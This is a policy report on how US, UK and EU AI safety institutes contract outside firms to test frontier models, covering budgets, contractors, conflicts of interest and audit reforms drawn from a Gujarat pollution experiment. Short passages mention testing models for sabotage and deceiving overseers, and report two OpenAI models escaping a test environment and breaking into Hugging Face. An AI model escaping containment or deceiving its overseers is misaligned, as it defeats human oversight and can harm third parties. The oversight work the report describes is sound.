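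Analygence's known contracts suggest that it relies more on government work than SecureBio does. If so, it has less reason to please developers. The institute may therefore have chosen a more independent tester, though one with less obvious experience of frontier models.

The order ran until 31 August 2026, with no option to extend it. It is unclear whether NIST has hired Analygence or anyone else to continue the work.

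### New contracts in 2026

GBS Solutions beat 19 other bidders to win a NIST contract worth about $7.3 million over four years for help with AI standards and NIST's guidance on managing AI risks, according to OrangeSlices AI's *GBS beats out 19 to win NIST Artificial Intelligence Standards Development*. It is NIST's largest known AI support contract of 2026, worth more than twice the shared ceiling for the five chemistry and biology agreements, but it has little to do with testing models.

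The institute also looked for a company to run open-weight models for it. Large models need expensive computers even when they are free to download. NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), published in February, called for a company that could make a new model available within a few business days of its release. The company would have to check that the model was working properly, because a badly configured model could score lower on a test than it should. It also couldn't keep records of the institute's use, a rule that would help keep test questions secret.

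NIST expected to choose a hosting company by the end of June, but no award is publicly known. The company would provide the computers, but the institute would still need its own staff or another contractor to design the tests and interpret the results.

Another planned contract may never have gone ahead. In March 2025, NIST sought companies that could test how well models write software and carry out AI research, and whether the models might sabotage that work or deceive the people overseeing it (NIST, 2025). Suppliers had only ten days to respond. No award is publicly known here either, although AI now does a growing share of the research at leading developers.

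The institute has its own chemistry and biology team and a cyber team. Both run tests and work with outside evaluators. None of the institute's teams was hiring at the end of September 2026, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

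## The European AI Office's six-part safety tender

Unlike the American and British institutes, the European AI Office can demand access to a model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and enforces the EU's AI Act. In 2025 it issued a €9.08 million tender for outside specialists to help with that work, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

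The tender has six lots, which the Commission awards separately. Five each cover one kind of risk. One of these is "loss of control", which concerns AI systems that deceive people or act by themselves in ways people can't easily stop. Another is "sociotechnical" risk, which includes discrimination and threats to free speech. The sixth lot pays for software, cloud computing and methods for testing AI agents.

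| Lot | Budget | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | Unclear |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | Unclear |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor, lead unclear |
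| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult and Spark |
| 6. Testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Unclear |

The budgets come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a forum post by someone who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts. The figures are what the Commission planned to spend, so the signed contracts may be worth less.

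### Who won

FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that researches AI safety and red-teams models, leads the first lot for three years. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), names SecureBio and SaferAI as partners. Among the subcontractors, GovAI works on threat models, Nemesys Insights provides expertise on CBRN weapons, and Equistamp does the engineering.

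SecureBio and SaferAI each now have work from two of the three institutes. SecureBio also holds one of the US institute's chemistry and biology agreements, and SaferAI reviewed the UK institute's risk assessment methods. This overlap could make results easier to compare between countries, but if SecureBio's biologists overlook a danger, both the US institute and the European AI Office may miss it.

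The Technopolis Group, a consultancy, appears to lead the sociotechnical lot. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists collaborators, including academic experts from Leiden and Oxford. The work began with a meeting in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028.

Neither FAR.AI nor Technopolis names the lead contractors for the other four lots, which account for two-thirds of the budget.

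Bids were due on 25 August 2025, according to *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025). GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, the Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task. Technopolis therefore started about five months after the deadline. NIST chose its five chemistry and biology contractors in only two months, although it promised them much less work.

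SamuelK complained in July 2025 that EU AI contracts usually went to the same consultants because they understood the paperwork. The complaint is plausible, though his company had an interest in persuading new bidders to apply. He advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner, and thought every bidder would need at least one significant earlier project. These hurdles may explain why small specialist groups bid together for the first lot. The sociotechnical lot went to an established consultancy, though its partners were more specialised.

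The first lot's budget is small for what it covers. Six organisations share €600,000 a year for work on nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemistry and biology. Paying the participants in a laboratory study as large as Active Site's could use more than a fifth of the three-year budget.

### From a workshop to a verdict on a model

The contractors on the first lot begin by holding workshops with the AI Office. Together they produce a risk model, scenarios, and thresholds that mark when a model's abilities become worrying. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, sets out similar tasks for all five risks.

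Suppose a workshop considers a biology graduate who wants to grow a dangerous virus. The participants divide the attempt into steps, such as getting materials, growing the virus and working out why an experiment failed. They might conclude that AI helps most with the last step. If 10% of graduates could fix a particular failed experiment using only the internet, the participants might set the threshold for a dangerous model at 20%, double that rate.

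The contractors then need a test that shows whether a new model has reached the threshold. They can use existing tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test that SecureBio (2026) plans to supply, but they also have to write new ones to cover gaps. A human uplift study could connect test scores to the threshold. For example, if models that answer at least 60% of the questions correctly tend to raise graduates' success rate to 20%, then 60% becomes the warning score.

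Suppose a new model answers 66 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 75%, so the AI Office couldn't be sure that the model's true ability was above the warning score. With the same percentage on 400 questions, the interval would be about 61% to 71%, and the office could be fairly confident that it was.

Even then, the score would only suggest that the model could help a real person. Under the tender, the AI Office could order red teaming or a new uplift study from the contractors on demand. The contractors must also create a standard procedure and reporting template so that the office can compare results across models.

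The contractors gain more influence from setting the threshold than from writing the questions. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model will pass even a well-made test.

The tender also lets the AI Office make some decisions that developers have mostly made for themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the office enforces the law using definitions it has little power over. Developers still partly decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. If the workshops go well, the office will have its own answers to these questions for the five risks in the tender.

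The office's staff can reject a threshold that the contractors suggest, but only if they recognise that it is a bad one. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI safety unit had more than 40 people. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Such a team should be good at checking a hacking test, but it may have few people who could find a mistake in a virology question.

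### Private tests and the contract terms

The tender notice requires the new tests to be private to the Commission, so developers shouldn't be able to practise on them.

The notice's summary of the work doesn't cover how the Commission would score bids or what it would require on independence and confidentiality. The Commission's standard service contract covers some of these points, but the terms for a particular tender can differ.

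Under the standard contract, the EU owns what a contractor creates for it, and the contractor keeps ownership of its earlier work. If those terms apply here, SecureBio can go on licensing its virology test to OpenAI, but it would need the Commission's permission to license a new test it wrote under the tender. These terms are stricter than those in Faculty's December 2024 order in the UK, which let Faculty reuse its work unless the institute objected.

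The standard contract also requires contractors to keep information confidential, prevent conflicts of interest and report any that arise. EU spending rules let the Commission reject a bidder if other interests could harm the bidder's work. These rules are more useful than the US institute's agreement with Scale AI, which has no published conflict-of-interest terms. But they don't limit how much a contractor can earn from developers, so their effect depends on how strictly officials apply them.

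### The power to demand a model

The tender notice cites three articles of the AI Act. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether developers follow the Act. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, and Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to act on the findings.

The AI Office can use Article 92 to check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the information it has obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, especially after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult a board of representatives from the EU's member states.

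The Commission can then request access to the model through an API, a connection that lets the testers' software send questions to the model. It can also request access through other technical means, including source code. It must give reasons for the request and set a deadline.

If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can use Article 93 to ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these legally binding.

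Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

These powers also make the contractors' work easier to challenge legally. A developer facing a recall will have lawyers looking for ambiguous questions, arbitrary thresholds, and payments to the contractor from the developer's competitors. A tester who works for OpenAI, for example, might have a reason to be harsh about Anthropic. The UK and US institutes can use a slightly flawed test as one piece of evidence among many, but the Commission may have to defend its tests in court.

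It is unclear whether Article 92 covers unreleased models. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and a developer could argue that its unreleased model is exempt. The Commission could reply that, according to the Act's introduction, developers of the most capable models are expected to test them before release, so the law can't apply only to finished products. The Commission seems to have a reasonable case, but a developer could delay an evaluation by contesting it.

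### Contractors are not the Act's "independent experts"

Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. FAR.AI and Technopolis won contracts for technical help, such as designing tests and briefing officials. These contracts don't make them Article 92 experts and don't by themselves give them a right to see any developer's model.

The Commission can appoint experts from its scientific panel or elsewhere. They must have AI expertise, be independent of every AI developer and be able to work carefully and objectively. The panel's members have served in a personal capacity since June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

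The independence rule could create a problem for SecureBio, which licenses tests to several developers. The Commission might accept a SecureBio biologist who has no personal dealings with those companies, or it might decide that SecureBio's income from them disqualifies its employees too. In that case, SecureBio could still write the test, and the AI Office's own staff or an appointed expert could run it. This would be sensible anyway, because the organisation that wrote the test wouldn't be the only one judging the results.

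The AI Office is also developing standards for evaluators that developers commission to help them meet their own duties under the Act. It presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts asked for clearer criteria for financial and management independence, and the office warned that its views could still change.

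That scoring system doesn't automatically apply to the tender's contractors, who were chosen months before the workshop. But it would be strange for the Commission to let the contractors who help it check developers be less independent than the people developers hire.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties under the Act began. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

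The office was already under pressure to be more active after an incident in July, when two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, as OpenAI confirmed. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post.

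By late November the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which their models had breached containment. It wanted to know whether the incidents affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions.

The Commission's account of the panel's November meeting mentions these requests but no evaluation of a model under Article 92, so the office doesn't seem to have used that power yet. This may be because the Act expects the office, on questions about compliance, to find out first whether information from the developer is enough. The contractors had also had less than a year to build their tests.

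No contractor is publicly known to have tested an unreleased model under the tender. FAR.AI's consortium has to provide assessments of frontier models, but it could do many of them on models that anyone can use.

Contractors or other outsiders could eventually get much closer access to AI developers. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside developers' offices, according to Martino Lena. The AI Office plans an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether these evaluators should see training data, incident records and models that a company uses only internally. It also asks what they should be allowed to publish and whether they should have to wait before moving between certain jobs.

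The call cites a paper by GovAI as an example of the approach. GovAI is also a subcontractor on the first lot, so the Commission is drawing on the ideas of an organisation that its tender helps to fund. This is not improper, since GovAI published its proposal and other groups can submit theirs. But organisations that evaluate models have an interest in rules that require more evaluation, and the office should keep that in mind when it reads their proposals.

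### What is known about the contractors' ties

SecureBio has the clearest commercial ties to developers of any known contractor under the tender. It is a partner in the first lot rather than its leader, but it provides the biology tests, so the consortium couldn't easily leave it out to avoid a conflict of interest.

FAR.AI describes itself as independent. Its announcement doesn't mention any income from developers or rules for handling such income, but the announcement is a short press release, so the omission is weak evidence either way. FAR.AI leads one lot and does the red teaming for another, so the Commission has more reason to ask about its income than about that of most contractors.

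Technopolis has a different potential conflict. It helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can sign to help show they comply with the Act. Under the tender, it is designing tests and a "technical compliance toolkit" to help enforce the Act. Even if no developer has ever paid it, a consultancy that worked on the code may be slow to notice a risk that the code overlooks.

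The Future of Life Institute reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, have accused large technology companies of using privileged access to the code's drafting to weaken it. The Commission maintained that all participants had equal opportunities. The accusation concerned the drafting process as a whole, and the institute's report doesn't mention Technopolis.

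For these two lots alone, the Commission must check 11 organisations and the individual academics. A developer's payment to Equistamp could matter as much as one to FAR.AI, because a mistake in the software that runs a test can change a model's score even if the questions stay the same.

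## Do commercial ties to developers compromise the testing?

Several of the contractors best placed to test frontier models also do business with the companies that make them. None of these contractors is publicly known to have biased a result to please a developer. But the institutes' published contracts do little to prevent such bias, and hardly anyone outside government could detect it.

### Five kinds of tie

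A contractor could judge a developer's model leniently, leak a test to the developer, or use one developer's secrets to help another. It could also shape a test to suit its own products or earlier work. Which of these problems are most likely depends on the kind of commercial tie.

| Tie | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to developers | Faculty tests models for OpenAI and resells them | Lenient findings, because a bad result could cost the contractor a customer |
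| A developer's ownership stake | Meta owns almost half of Scale AI | Misuse of rivals' secrets, and lenient findings about the owner |
| The same tests sold to developers and governments | SecureBio licenses its biology tests to several developers | Leaked tests, because developers can prepare their models for the questions |
| Other government work | Technopolis helped prepare the EU's Code of Practice and now designs tests for enforcing the law | Tests shaped to suit the contractor's earlier work |
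| Staff moves | Alexandr Wang left Scale for Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board | Misuse of secrets that a person remembers |

Selling the same tests to developers and governments can mislead the governments even if everyone is honest. Suppose a contractor licenses 200 questions about dangerous viruses to a developer, whose engineers adjust their model until it refuses nearly all of them. The government's institute then uses the same questions and finds that the model answers only 10%, though it might have answered 60% of a new set. The institute would think the model much safer than it is.

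Other government work is the mildest tie. It can even help, because a contractor with several government clients depends less on developers.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers cooperate with outside testing voluntarily, so a tester may avoid harsh findings to keep its access to future models. This pressure applies to an unpaid nonprofit as much as to a company like Faculty.

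Evaluators can also have political or philosophical ties. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism. Many people in that movement worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, so this tie would probably make an evaluator too harsh rather than too lenient. A list of a contractor's customers wouldn't reveal this tie.

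### A conflict of interest is not proof of bias

A firm can have a conflict of interest for years without acting on it. Neither the Guardian's report on Faculty nor Google's reaction to Meta's investment in Scale gave evidence that a finding had been distorted.

That is only weak evidence that the testing was fair, because a distorted finding would probably stay hidden. Institutes and contractors keep many test questions secret, and the US institute seems to have stopped publishing its results.

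An institute could check a contractor for bias by having a second tester evaluate the same models. Suppose the two testers agree closely about models from companies that buy nothing from the contractor, but the contractor rates its own customers' safeguards ten points higher than the second tester does. If that pattern held across enough models, it would be hard to explain without some kind of bias. No institute is known to have published such a comparison.

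The evidence from other industries is better. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research on two credit rating agencies, which judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

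### What the procurement rules require

The main US rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). They require officials to look for organisational conflicts of interest before awarding a contract, and to avoid or reduce any serious ones. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a law firm's guide, lists three categories that have emerged from past legal disputes:

- impaired objectivity, when a contractor's other interests could affect its judgement
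- biased ground rules, when a contractor helps to write the requirements for work it could later win
- unequal access to information, when a contractor can use private information from one job to compete for another

The government has been slow to put these categories into the regulation. It proposed new conflict rules in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). A wider rewrite of the FAR left those rules out, and officials planned to handle them separately, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45*. Agencies already use the rewritten FAR through temporary exceptions to the old text while formal rulemaking continues (George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2026). The three categories therefore still seem to depend mostly on past disputes.

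The FAR covers purchases, so it applies to NIST's orders from SecureBio and Analygence. It doesn't apply to Scale's unpaid research agreement.

The UK's Procurement Act 2023 took effect in February 2025, and its rules on conflicts of interest mainly concern people acting for the buyer, such as officials, ministers and outside advisers. The buyer must look for conflicts among them and stop any conflict from giving a supplier an unfair advantage. If it can't, it must exclude the supplier. The older 2015 regulations still cover purchases from supplier lists set up under them, and let a buyer turn down a firm whose other interests could harm its work.

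The EU's Financial Regulation requires the European Commission to check, before awarding a contract, that the bidder has no conflicting interests that could harm the work. This requirement comes closest to a direct check on whether a contractor's customers could affect its testing.

Suppose a biology testing firm earns 40% of its income from OpenAI. An institute wants the firm to set a threshold for dangerous abilities, then test new models from OpenAI and Google.

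In the United States, the firm's objectivity would be in doubt for both models, because it might be lenient with OpenAI and harsh on OpenAI's competitor. The firm could also bias the ground rules by setting a threshold that only its own test can measure, then selling that test to the institute the next year. NIST could reduce these risks by hiring the firm only to write questions and having Battelle or Signature Science set the threshold and run the tests.

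In the UK, the firm's sales to OpenAI wouldn't by themselves trigger the conflict-of-interest rules in the Procurement Act 2023, but they would if one of the firm's scientists had helped DSIT write the tender. If DSIT used the existing supplier list, it could reject the firm under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. Otherwise it would have to rely on the contract, whose standard terms let it end the work if the firm mishandles a conflict.

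The European Commission would have to consider the firm's sales to AI developers before awarding it the contract. It could reject the firm, or decide that it was safe enough to let the firm write test questions. It probably couldn't appoint the firm as one of the AI Act's independent experts.

None of these rules sets a percentage of income at which a firm becomes too dependent on a developer, so an official has to decide. The official would first need to know how much the developer pays the firm.

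### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make private inspectors more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has made many of its more polluting plants hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator.

Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees ($800) at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

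Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on the 473 plants that needed these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per audit, enough to do the work properly.
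- Engineering colleges made surprise visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants that had stayed under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the colleges'.

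Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%.

The plants also cut their average emissions by 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that Duflo and colleagues belong to. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of plants' readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

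Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more honestly under the new system, so its success didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Every plant in the new system got every part of it, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. But Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to work best together. For example, rechecks help less if plants can still choose their auditors, because an auditor with a reputation for leniency will get more work.

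Gujarat's regulator approved the random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 but didn't introduce them until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the research. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee.

### What carries over to AI testing

An institute chooses and pays its contractor, so the contractor already works under something like the new system in Gujarat. The remaining problem is the contractor's other business with developers. The results from the Gujarat firms that worked under both systems are encouraging on this point. These firms became much more honest when someone other than the plants assigned and paid them, even though they still had ordinary customers among the polluting plants.

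However, Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so an auditor could easily draw one that had never been its customer. There are only a few frontier developers, so a contractor that sells to several of them will often have to test a customer's model.

Rechecking is the easiest part to copy. Suppose a contractor marks one model's answers to 600 chemistry questions, about as many as in Scale's DualChem test. An independent chemist could re-mark a random sample of 120 answers in 20 hours, at ten minutes each. If the contractor had wrongly marked 10% of all the answers in the developer's favour, the chemist should find about 12 errors. If it had wrongly marked only 1% that way, the sample would have about a 26% chance of containing none of the errors.

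The chemist would check only how the contractor marked the answers, not which questions it chose. A contractor could mark every answer correctly and still leave out the subject in which its customer's model is most dangerous. To find that omission, the institute would need another specialist to write a separate set of questions.

An accuracy bonus is harder to copy. In Gujarat, two people could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but red teamers often try different attacks, and one may find a danger that the other missed. If the institute paid them for agreeing with each other, it would penalize the one who found the danger.

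Random assignment also needs enough qualified testers. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, and each organisation tends to specialise. Random assignment could still work on a small scale. NIST has agreements with five organisations for chemistry and biology tests, so it could draw lots among those able to do a particular job.

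The governments' powers differ too. A plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity. In the US and UK, a developer that dislikes the assigned tester can refuse to provide an unreleased model. The European AI Office's legal powers make it more like Gujarat's regulator.

Random assignment and rechecks may not cut bias in AI testing by 80%. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have invented their readings, and there is no evidence that the institutes' contractors have done anything similar. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

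### The case for using firms that work with developers

The institutes would lose many of the best testers if they took the simplest approach and excluded every firm that sells to developers. People who have tested several unreleased models for developers know what a misconfigured model looks like and which safeguards usually fail. NIST's 2024 request for chemistry and biology suppliers favoured firms with this kind of experience.

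Many experts on frontier AI own shares in a developer, often because they used to work there, and excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the person leading an audit should own no shares directly in the company, while other team members should disclose theirs.

Defenders of the contractors can also argue that having a government client removes some of the pressure to please developers. The institute sets the questions and receives the findings, so a developer can't end the contract because it dislikes a result. The contractor also has a reason to be honest, because the institute won't want to rehire it if it misses something important.

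This is a good argument, but its strength depends on how much the contractor earns from institutes and from developers. SecureBio's one known US order was worth $331,800. If a contractor earned that much from an institute and $3 million a year from a developer, it would have more to lose by upsetting the developer. SecureBio hasn't published how much it earns from developers, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

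The institute may feel pressure as well. In the US and UK it needs developers' cooperation, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them even when a contractor does the testing.

The case for using firms with commercial ties to developers is strongest when the institute can check their work. It can inspect test questions or software before using them. It is much harder to check a red teamer's judgement that a model's safeguards are good enough, or a threshold for how dangerous a model has to be before anyone acts. Institutes should be stricter about ties when they hire firms to judge safeguards or set thresholds.

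### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties. They also recommend public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard already calls for evaluators to disclose their financial dependence. The forum's founding members include SecureBio and RAND.

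A list of a contractor's customers isn't enough to judge its conflicts of interest, because a contractor that earns 2% of its income from OpenAI has a much smaller conflict than one that earns 60%. In other industries, rules often treat an auditor as dependent on a client that provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues think the limit for AI might have to be higher because there are so few developers.

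A limit on the share of fees from each client could also miss dependence on the industry as a whole. Suppose a firm earns £5 million a year in fees, and three developers each pay it £700,000. Each provides 14%, just below a 15% limit, but together they provide 42%. An institute should ask for both the individual and combined shares. It could keep the exact amounts confidential and publish a range.

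Disclosing commercial ties doesn't remove a contractor's incentive to be lenient. Disclosure helps only if the institute acts on it, for example by choosing another tester or rechecking more of the work.

Recusal goes further, because the contractor stays out of work that involves its customers. It works well when only one or two developers are customers. If Scale recused itself from testing Meta's models, the institute could use another firm for those. But a contractor that serves most frontier developers would have almost nothing left to test, and the institute would lose the contractor's expertise.

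Contractors could instead recuse individual employees. One group would work for developers and another for the institute, with separate files and no shared projects for a fixed period. This protects secrets fairly well but does less to prevent leniency, since both groups depend on the same company's income.

### Accreditation

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several levels, in which testers show an outside body that they meet certain standards. They also want a separate body to audit the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, and which can inspect auditors' work and punish them. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI. These organisations could gain from more demand for audits, though the proposed rules would also restrict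 them.

Singapore already has a scheme for firms that test generative AI applications. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* promises these firms formal recognition and introductions to possible customers. That could help a buyer find a competent tester, but a competent tester isn't necessarily independent of developers.

Gujarat's auditors commonly filed false reports, even though they held certificates that the regulator renewed every two years. Accreditation probably does little to prevent bias unless the accrediting body rechecks real audits and is willing to remove firms that fail.

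### Random assignment and pooled fees

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes the system closest to Gujarat's. The clearinghouse would be a US federal body that accredits auditors and, as a neutral intermediary, assigns them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors. A developer could no longer pick the most lenient firm, and an auditor would have less reason to please the developer.

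The main weakness is that developers could choose whether to join. A company that expected a bad result could stay out, and a member that received one could threaten to leave. The government could reduce this problem by buying AI systems only from developers that accept independent audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend including auditing requirements in public purchasing.

The clearinghouse could also be open to political influence. The Federation of American Scientists expects recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent, so it wants private auditors to do the technical work under government oversight. But a clearinghouse that answers to the White House could assign a friendly auditor to one company and a hostile one to another. Assigning auditors by lottery would make such favoritism harder.

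A nonprofit could run the fund instead, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes. The proposal would require assessors to have a record of red teaming and good internal security. It cites the AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute initially ran, as a precedent. That fund used pooled money to support the development of SecureBio's virology test.

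The amounts wouldn't have to be large. If five developers each paid $4 million a year, the fund would have twice the US institute's current budget.

Pooling audit fees wouldn't remove every conflict of interest, because a contractor paid from the fund could still sell training data or consulting to the same developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want firms to keep auditing strictly separate from other services. They also suggest that insurers could pay for audits, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. They don't recommend a particular payment method because there is little evidence on which works best, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

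### Testers that don't sell to developers

Another way to avoid conflicts is to use organisations that can't take developers' money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors for the government's classified cyber tests. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers. The centres also have secure buildings and staff who know the agencies involved.

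These centres depend heavily on the Defense Department and other agencies, so they may be reluctant to criticise the government's own tests. They may also have less experience with unreleased models than firms that work for developers. But the institutes could use both, paying a firm like SecureBio to write the questions and a research centre to run and mark the test. This wouldn't require a new law or agency.

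The White House has encouraged developers to choose their own auditors. In early December 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit. Some of the institutes' contractors are obvious candidates for this work. If developers hire them, the institutes will have even more trouble finding experienced testers without ties to the companies they test.

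## Does contracting displace academic researchers?

Only one of the 29 outside organisations known to have done testing or related work for the three institutes belongs to a university, although universities might seem an obvious place to find testers who don't sell services to developers.

Contracting displaces academic researchers if it leaves them with less research money, less access to frontier models or less influence over what the institutes test than they would otherwise have had. It has probably cost universities little money, and there is no good evidence that it has reduced academics' access to models. There is a stronger case that it has reduced their influence, but this is still unproven.

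### Counting the universities

The UK institute has had at least 13 suppliers since 2023. Only Imperial College Projects, which ran a laboratory trial, belongs to a university. Its £210,281 contract is about 1% of the £22.1 million in UK contracts with published prices.

In the United States, NIST chose six organisations for paid test development and has unpaid research agreements with two others, Scale AI and OpenMined. None of these eight is a university, nor is any of the 11 organisations known to work on the European tender, including the six named in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The total across all the institutes is 29 organisations, counting Deloitte, SecureBio and SaferAI once each although they each work for two institutes.

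Several of the contractors that aren't universities are nonprofit research groups, such as RAND Europe and SecureBio, rather than commercial firms.

The count leaves out academics who take part as individuals. Technopolis works with experts from Leiden and Oxford, and other contractors may hire professors to write questions. DSIT hasn't named the people who built tests for its £2.3 million evaluation fund. It also hid the purpose of one Faculty order and published some notices only after the work was over, so other contracts could be missing from the count.

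The biggest gap in the evidence is in Europe, where the lead contractors for four of the tender's six lots are unclear. If universities led all four, they would control two-thirds of the budget.

The notices also do not name the losing bidders. DSIT received 18 bids for its £5 million cyber and autonomy contract, 13 of them from small or medium-sized businesses. Universities could have made anywhere from zero to five of the bids.

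### Grants are worth more to universities than contracts

The UK AI Security Institute's first grant scheme paid up to £200,000 to each of 20 projects, 17 of them led by universities, according to *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. If all 17 got the full amount, they received £3.4 million in total, about 16 times the value of Imperial's contract.

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend, in July 2025. Its first 60 grantees include professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford, along with nonprofits such as LawZero. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund's total at £27 million, more than all the UK contracts with published prices.

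Some of that money is private, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the fund. Academics who take these grants therefore also have a financial link to developers, though a less direct one than Faculty's.

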